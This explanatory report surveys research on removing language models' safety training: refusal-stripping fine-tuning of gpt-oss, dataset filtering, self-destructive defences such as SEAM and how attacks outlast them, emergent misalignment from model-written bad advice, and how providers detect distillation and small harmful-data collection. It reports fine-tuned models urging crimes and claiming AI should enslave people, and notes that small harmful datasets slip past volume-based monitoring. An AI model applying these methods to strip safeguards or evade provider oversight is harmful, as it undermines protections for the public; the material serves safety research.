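OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI added expert-level questions and training in searching the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, which are competition exercises in which the solver breaks into a test program to find a hidden piece of text.

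OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and, in biology, also with human experts and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web access. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had added training data aimed at that weakness.

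When a model stops refusing questions, its higher scores can look like new ability. On a biology test with long written answers, human experts scored about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, and the retrained version scored higher than the experts. The model may have known much of the material before retraining. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, which lets a model look up facts it hasn't learned, so new expertise was probably the smaller part of the gain.

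Cybersecurity gives a cleaner test of ability, because the original gpt-oss never refused the tasks. Training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and the score remained below o3's. On simulated networks, where a model has to combine several steps into one attack, every model scored 0% without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge.

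The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI's internal risk policy defines a level of ability called High, which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The company had already judged o3 to be below High in both subjects, and the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without web access. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little to what attackers could already do, and the results contributed to its decision to do so.

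This comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But its specialist training data was fairly small and left out some important skills, so it may have underestimated what an attacker could get from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that further training on the dangerous documents removed from the model's original data might have achieved more. OpenAI had a conflict of interest too, because it was testing a product it wanted to release.

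Later models have made the 2025 comparison out of date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that open model, released in June 2026, about level overall with GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model matched the progress of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. OpenAI used different simulated networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an open model that gets a third of the way through such an attack is well ahead of one that can't complete any without hints.

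Developers now do some of the training that OpenAI expected an attacker to do. Axios reported that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to find security flaws, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who starts from a model like this may only need to remove its refusals, which Fasano and colleagues did for a small fraction of the budget Wallace and colleagues imagined.

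As open models get stronger, it becomes easier to argue that the next release adds little risk, even as the total risk rises. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could bring open models to High capability without any single release standing out. A developer therefore has to assess how dangerous a model is in itself, as well as how much more dangerous it is than the alternatives.

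There is less evidence for biology. CAISI tested general science, where GLM-5.2 solved 74.5% of a set of hard problems and the best closed model solved 83.0%, but such problems don't measure practical laboratory skill. Later open models are clearly better than gpt-oss at hacking and may well be better at biology too, but these tests can't establish that.

### Why a generator's mistakes matter

OpenAI could draw on expert data and reliable graders, but an attacker who uses a language model to write the training data depends on the information that model can provide. Errors in the data matter little if the aim is to remove refusals, but they matter a great deal if the aim is to teach new knowledge.

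Training makes the response in each pair more probable, whether or not it is true. A model trained on a confident answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia learns to answer directly, just as it would from an answer that named Canberra. Every pair in a dataset reinforces that habit, so even a set full of errors can teach compliance. But the facts differ from pair to pair, and the target model learns no correct information from a wrong one.

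The effect of an error also depends on the target model. If the target can already answer correctly, one bad example may not override what it learned in its original training. Otherwise, it may learn the error or nothing useful. Repeated mistakes by the generator are worse for the attacker than scattered ones, because the target has more chance to learn them.

Fluent mistakes are also hard to remove. A computer can check whether a program runs, but checking an answer about laboratory work may take an expert or an experiment, and an attacker with that expertise would need the model less. Many measures of harm can't detect these mistakes either. For example, CAISI's test of sensitive biology questions scores whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the detail is accurate.

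The available evidence supports only part of this account. Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave worse answers to trivia questions, which is consistent with harm from poor data, but they didn't vary the accuracy of the training answers. OpenAI's cybersecurity work comes closer to testing it. Wallace and colleagues had a stronger internal model attempt some of the practice puzzles, then trained gpt-oss to imitate only the successful attempts, but its results didn't improve. They also had gpt-oss reword the solutions in its own style, in case the difference in style between the two models was the problem, and that didn't help either.

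Correct examples from a better model are therefore not always enough to raise a target model's ability. This fits the researchers' view that gpt-oss failed mainly because it planned and used tools poorly, despite extensive earlier training in both. The result doesn't show that accurate data would be equally useless for teaching facts.

In a different experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used deliberately false data. They trained models from scratch on text from which they had removed dangerous biology, and hoped that also teaching the models false biology would make real biology harder to learn later. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a collection of biology papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes, and mixed the results into the last phase of training.

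Training on the false papers seemed to slow later learning slightly, but had no convincing benefit beyond that of removing the real ones. It often raised the models' scores on a test of the knowledge the researchers wanted to suppress. False text shouldn't teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models became familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better on multiple-choice questions. The errors also didn't form a consistent picture, which may have made them harder to learn.

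This complicates the claim that a generator's errors simply pass to the target. Scattered errors may have little effect on the target, and a model's test score may rise without the model learning anything true. But the training data were documents rather than instruction-response pairs. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on accurate answers and another on inaccurate answers to the same requests, then have experts grade what each copy writes.

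### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If small sets of unaligned data work because the target model has already learned the harmful material, a developer can try to prevent it from learning that material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this for biology in their main experiment. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full data and the others on versions from which a filter had removed documents related to biological threats.

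The filter works in two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for terms that are common in a reference collection of sensitive biology papers. It passes any document with fewer than two of them, which covers more than 90% of the text.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

The second stage keeps harmless documents that use the same vocabulary. Because it checks so few documents, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers also tested a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

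O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested the models without showing the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering did not measurably reduce the models' abilities in other subjects.

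The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. That is more than ten thousand times as much text as the 100 answers that removed refusals in *Shadow Alignment*. The filtered models still resisted this training, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary training on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a competing defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

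Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well, but those that also had circuit breaking did not, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

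How serious this is depends on where the text comes from. If an attacker can find the answer with a search engine, the model adds little by repeating it. The danger is greater when the model can combine many documents or apply them to a new problem, which these short questions didn't test. A company that keeps its model private could even benefit from the weakness by training the model without the dangerous material and supplying that material only to approved researchers.

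OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount from several other biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. With their refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. Halving a source may leave enough for a large model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. Comparing two different models also gives weaker evidence than comparing matched models trained with and without the filter.

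How well thorough filtering works in the largest models is still uncertain. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, scored only about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test even without filtering, and had no training as chat assistants. A larger model might work out missing facts from related science. Filtering also does little to prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive messages. But where filtering works, an attacker needs a large supply of accurate text, and a generator's mistakes become an obstacle.

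### Making harmful training damage the model

Another approach leaves the knowledge in place and tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) proposes one such method, called SEAM. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so the defender can succeed by making those two goals conflict.

The method depends on gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful pairs and g_o the gradient for ordinary ones. When an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the ordinary loss changes by about

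change in ordinary loss ≈ −η × (g_h · g_o)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing directions. If both have length 1 and their product is −0.5, a step of 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 but raises the ordinary loss by about 0.05, so the model gets better at harmful answers and worse at ordinary ones.

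Before releasing the model, the developer trains it to produce this conflict by minimising

total loss = unlearning + α × refusal + β × similarity(g_h, g_o)

The similarity term pushes the gradients apart. The unlearning term makes the harmful answers less probable, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage in taking them. The refusal term teaches the model to decline harmful requests and helps keep it stable. The numbers α and β set the balance. Calculating exactly how each parameter affects the similarity would take far too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by shifting the parameters slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

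They report that mild attacks on models trained this way produced little harmful output, while intense attacks made the models collapse. However, like Liu and colleagues, they took the harmful pairs for both the defence and the attack from BeaverTails, though they used different examples for each.

### Why the protection wears off

The gradients are only made to conflict near the parameters that the developer released. Each step of an attack changes the parameters, and nothing forces the new gradients to oppose each other. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) argues that other built-in defences have a similar weakness. The study examined fifteen defences, including SEAM. Some prepare a model for small changes to its parameters or internal activity, and others prepare it for a short simulated attack. An attacker can keep training for as long as it takes after the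 developer has settled on a defence and released the model.

To test this, the researchers applied six of the defences to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails for three passes. They repeated the attack at three learning rates, which control the size of each training step, for a total of 72 runs. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which TamperBench also uses, and ability as average accuracy on 600 questions.

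Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372, but the smallest increase was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is better evidence. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, three rounds of training erased practically all the benefit of the defenses. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

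Some other combinations resisted the attack better or left the attacker with a less capable model. The table shows four results at the highest learning rate. Vaccine and VAA are designed to preserve refusals when the parameters or internal activity change. CTRAP, like SEAM, is designed to make harmful training destroy the model.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after attack | Ability before attack | Ability after attack |
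|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attacker got a model that was more harmful and more able than the one the developer had released. With CTRAP, the attacked model lost some ability but did not come close to collapsing. VAA did much better. On Qwen3 it left a model that scored about as well as random guessing on four-option questions, and on Zephyr it kept harmfulness low throughout. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version, so ordinary users would also get a much weaker model.

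Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting, with one dataset, and they didn't test SEAM, whose stronger coupling might last longer than CTRAP's. They also can't tell whether VAA would have protected Zephyr through a longer attack. Their results agree with those from TamperBench. A developer who releases a model with one of these defences can expect it to delay a determined attacker but not to stop one.

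Filtering has lasted longer in tests, plausibly because a filtered model has to learn the material from the beginning. The other defences mostly hide or block knowledge that is still in the model, so an attacker only has to recover it. But 10,000 steps is still a finite limit, and the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could regain knowledge, while Zloczower and colleagues tested whether it would give harmful answers. A few unaligned pairs might make a filtered model willing to answer questions about biological threats, and its fluent answers would often be wrong.

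## Model-written bad advice that changes behaviour more widely

A generator's mistakes can also damage the target model in ways that have little to do with its knowledge. In 2025 researchers reported that training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, the model may suggest crimes when a user asks for quick ways to earn money.

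The data behind this wider change in behaviour pairs ordinary requests with answers that are wrong, reckless or unsafe. It differs from the usual unaligned data because none of the requests is harmful. A filter that checks requests would find nothing, and one that checks answers for forbidden subjects might not find much either.

### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the original experiment, which they first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks adapted from an earlier safety study. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and the requests didn't mention security.

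The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm and removed incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

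Three control conditions helped to narrow down the cause:

- One model learned from secure code written for similar tasks.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that asked for it openly, for instance to teach a class.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests, as in the attacks by Qi and colleagues.

None of them showed similar misbehaviour on the eight questions. The third control matters most for screening because the model trained to comply did answer harmful requests, while the models trained on insecure code usually still refused them. A provider that tested only for refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

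### Bad advice on other subjects

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues replaced the insecure code with model-written bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Betley and colleagues reported that up to 40% of the resulting answers were misaligned, twice the rate they had found with insecure code and GPT-4o. A 14-billion-parameter model could reach that rate while 99% of its answers stayed coherent, so the training had not simply broken it.

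OpenAI tested more subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. It then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each request. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones included more technical detail.

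Training on any of the datasets of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. The subtle errors had a slightly larger effect on average and are also harder to catch in screening. OpenAI also produced the effect using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, so an attacker or a careless developer could cause it without a dataset of bad answers.

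Errors that aren't dangerous can also change behaviour more widely. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport. As the arithmetic answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, with little loss of general ability.

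It is less clear whether ordinary human mistakes would do the same. Most of the datasets are at least partly model-written. When OpenAI trained models on human-written data, the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned before training.

### How much bad data it takes, and how much good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the code dataset to produce even a mild effect. The researchers point out that these are not safe limits, because other poisoning studies have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares. At 5%, one pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment was already stronger, although the model's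 answers had not yet changed.

Mixing in ordinary chat data also weakens the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a paper about interpreting models' internal activity, used training sets that were half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one of its six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

To reverse the effect, OpenAI took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on fewer than 150 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from a different subject seems better at stopping the bad behaviour from spreading than at removing it from the original subject.

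Later studies suggest these cures may be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when asked to answer in a format resembling the code, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

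They also retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good examples. In the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. That rate is low, but a provider that tested only with the standard questions would probably have concluded that the retraining had fixed the model.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's alignment, and further risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a model that had recovered could become misaligned again. OpenAI used different data, so this doesn't overturn its result, but OpenAI's figure of fewer than 150 examples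 shouldn't serve as a general rule.

### Replications and failures in 2026

The widest replication so far is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which covers eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. It confirms that the effect exists, but its size varied widely across models, from 0.001 to 0.565 on an overall scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The highest-scoring model also lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, which may account for part of its score.

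Incorrect financial advice produced a rate of 18% on the original eight questions, while insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced an average rate of 0.00. Insecure code did make the models more discriminatory on a larger test, so the eight questions can miss a real change. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between these rates and model size, whereas Betley and colleagues had linked higher rates to larger and more capable models.

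Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model, had the lowest score. The researchers suggest that their training method, which adjusts only some parts of a model, may have bypassed much of this one's unusual design. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used different training settings and got very strong effects from an earlier model in the same series. It is too early to conclude that new models are immune.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and got rates of about 5%. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that the bad advice itself caused the misalignment.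 Rates of 20% to 60% are much harder to attribute to scoring or odd data.

### Competing explanations

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that surveyed experts did not predict emergent misalignment, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

Wang and colleagues attribute this wider change in behaviour to personas. In its original training, a model learns to write in the voices of many characters, including villains. Training on bad answers strengthens the internal patterns associated with these characters, which also leads to other kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers separated GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. This is better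 evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the relevant patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

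*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the persona account and explains the effect by similarity to the training data. The researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, although the content stayed the same. The internal changes that accompanied misbehaviour were similar for medical and financial advice but almost unrelated for medical advice and insecure code, which is hard to reconcile with a single shared persona.

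Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will later answer badly. Similarity also fits the results with code-like formats. It predicts where bad behaviour will appear better than it explains why one kind of bad answer leads to another, so it may complement the persona account more than replace it.

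Betley and colleagues proposed that whether training changes behaviour more widely depends on the intention the answers imply. Slipping a flaw into someone's program suggests malice, but giving a teacher a flawed example does not. Their control, in which the user openly asked for insecure code, supports this. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on that control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing. An innocent reason in the request therefore reduces the effect but does not reliably prevent it.

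Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point to a conflict between what a model writes and what it has learned. They trained models to state false versions of 12 well-known facts, then applied a simple classifier to the models' internal activity to measure how strongly they still represented the true versions. Misalignment rose with that measure, with a correlation of 0.96. OpenAI's results fit this explanation less well. Subtle errors should conflict less with a model's knowledge than obvious ones, but they did slightly more damage. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which OpenAI counted as incoherent.

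The survey paper finds that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject. This explanation could also be true if any of the others are.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training wears away earlier safety training. This theory has the weakest support as a complete explanation, because Betley and colleagues saw the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose, and OpenAI saw it in a version of GPT-4o without such training. Domingues and colleagues observe that each theory rests on different models, data and methods, so nobody has yet tested them directly against one another.

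### Whether anyone has used it maliciously

All of these results come from researchers' experiments, and none documents malicious use. Betley and colleagues and OpenAI's researchers both name data poisoning as a risk but describe no actual case of it.

An attacker would probably be trying to sabotage the model, since a model that still refuses most harmful requests is of little use to someone who wants them answered. This could also plausibly happen by accident, because a company may generate advice cheaply with a language model without checking it.

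### Checking for correctness as well as subject

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested two existing filters on 400 answers from each of several datasets. The filters were Llama Guard 4, a harmfulness classifier, and GPT-4o with instructions to score harm. The table gives the percentage of answers that each filter flagged. For false facts, it gives each filter's highest percentage on any one dataset.

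| Training answers | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 75.8 | 95.5 |
| Good medical advice | 18.3 | 0 |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8 | 0 |
| False facts | 2.25 | 1.25 |

Llama Guard flags text partly because of its subject. If a bank uploaded 6,000 examples of prudent advice, Llama Guard would wrongly flag about 2,900 of them. GPT-4o separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, so a provider can catch blatant cases cheaply. But the bad advice in this test was openly harmful, and the result may not hold for the subtle errors that did the most damage in OpenAI's study.

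Neither filter caught the false facts, because both screened for harmful content and the facts were harmless. Asking a judge model whether each answer is true would be a better check, but it would be unreliable for facts missing from the judge's training data. It might also reject correct information that is newer than that data, and people often fine-tune a model to add such information.

Wrong answers have legitimate uses, such as examples for a security course, so checking correctness is not enough. A reviewer also has to read the request and the answer together to judge whether the user wanted a flawed answer. The exchange is suspicious if the question was sincere and the answer is confidently wrong.

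Expert review is the most reliable check and the slowest. If a doctor needed five minutes per answer, 6,000 medical answers would take 500 hours. Sampling is far cheaper. If a share s of the answers is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If 5% of the answers are bad, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and the doctor would need about five hours to review it. The doctor must still recognise the error, and a single error doesn't distinguish a poisoned dataset from one with a few honest mistakes.

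Financial advice may be harder to review than medical advice, because whether it is sound depends on a person's income, debts and local law, which a short request often leaves out. Two competent advisers might disagree about the same answer. Code is easier to review because software can scan it for known types of flaw. But a test that only checks whether a program works won't show whether it is safe, and it still takes a specialist to find unusual flaws.

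Another approach is to predict the effect of a whole dataset before training. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues built a test with over 5,000 such predictions. A forecaster's score is how often it ranks a case that went wrong above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. A purpose-built system scored 0.80. It uses one model to inspect and rate the data, then a simple formula to combine those ratings with past results.

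The researchers then used the system to remove suspect examples from a real collection of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Models trained on the remaining examples showed less misalignment on multiple-choice tests, but the improvement in open conversation was too small to distinguish from chance. For now, such forecasts are more useful for deciding which datasets an expert should review than for replacing the expert, and a provider would still need to audit the model after training.

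## How model providers detect people collecting training data

When someone generates training data with a hosted model, the provider can look up every request and answer, along with the account, payment method and time. No later owner of the data has these records. The best public evidence of what providers can do with them comes from their efforts to stop competitors from copying their models.

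### Three campaigns against Claude

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms of service prohibit rivals from doing this with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it covertly. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

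| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought | Anthropic's evidence of who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers | Metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
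| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Hardly any of these exchanges would have looked suspicious alone. Anthropic's example of a typical request asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any customer might do. The request stood out because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic describes five main signals:

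- **Repeated structure.** Many requests followed the same template with small changes.
- **Narrow subjects.** Very heavy use concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable for training a model.
- **Coordinated timing.** DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, as if a program was spreading the work among them.
- **Shared payments.** Accounts that were supposedly separate used the same payment methods.
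- **Metadata.** Internet addresses and other technical details of the requests connected accounts to one another and to the companies.

Most of these signals have innocent explanations. A business testing a product may send thousands of nearly identical requests, and colleagues may share a company card. The case against an account gets stronger when several signals appear together.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers, which replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A provider therefore has to identify the whole group of accounts. Anthropic built tools to find coordinated accounts and began sharing technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers.

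Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together so quickly, so this is some of the better evidence that one organisation controlled the traffic.

All of this is Anthropic's own account. Outsiders can't inspect the metadata, and Anthropic doesn't name the industry partners that it says confirmed some of the findings. It also competes with the accused companies and uses the disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

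### The dispute and the policy response

In July 2026 the US government made a similar accusation. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The claim concerned Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Researchers quickly objected that there was no public evidence for it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

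China's Ministry of Commerce answered on behalf of the government, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after the American ones for copying to explain their quality.

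In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) sided with Anthropic in a joint advisory that names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the original three. The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their usage limits, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. They also recommend comparing records across companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

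The advisory makes the accusations more credible, but its details may not all be reliable. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

Anthropic has reported much larger campaigns since February. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is more than nine times the total for the three campaigns disclosed in February.

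In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explains that the estimate covers reasoning text, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A two-stage classifier screens for requests that try to extract this text. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start.

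The 90% to 99% figure is an internal estimate. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic has not yet faced a sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the measures at once, and doesn't know how long the improvement will last. The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but it could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic charges customers for some of the blocked requests.

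### Small collections of harmful answers

The distillers wanted useful abilities, while an attacker building unaligned data wants harmful answers. These goals can overlap, because coding skill can help with hacking. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) distilled the cyber abilities of leading US models. But switching off refusals doesn't take the huge number of exchanges needed to copy a broad ability.

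The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account. In the federated experiment, each hostile client needed only 500 examples, and Qi and colleagues removed most of a hosted model's refusals with 10. A single account could therefore collect a complete harmful dataset while sending less traffic than the average account in the three campaigns Anthropic reported. Closing the account within two hours could still be too late, because a program can request 500 answers in much less time.

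Volume is thus a weak signal for small harmful datasets, so the provider has to classify each exchange. This puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because even a single request for a harmful answer is suspicious in a way that a request for data analysis isn't. Providers already have harmfulness classifiers, trained on labelled or generated examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and can use them to block the answer and record the attempt.

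Several flags on an account can be much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the share of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final design refused. An honest customer with 670 exchanges would have about a 28% chance of at least one false flag. If the errors were independent, the chance of five or more would be only about 3 in 100,000. Someone who made 500 harmful requests would collect about 450 flags from a classifier that caught 90% of them.

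In practice the errors aren't independent. A toxicologist or a security instructor may trigger many false flags because their ordinary work resembles misuse, so the provider should review an account with a high count before banning it. The method also gets weaker as the dataset shrinks. Ten harmful requests might come from a data collector, a novelist or someone testing the model out of curiosity. The provider can refuse all ten, but it can't infer from so few that the sender plans to train a model.

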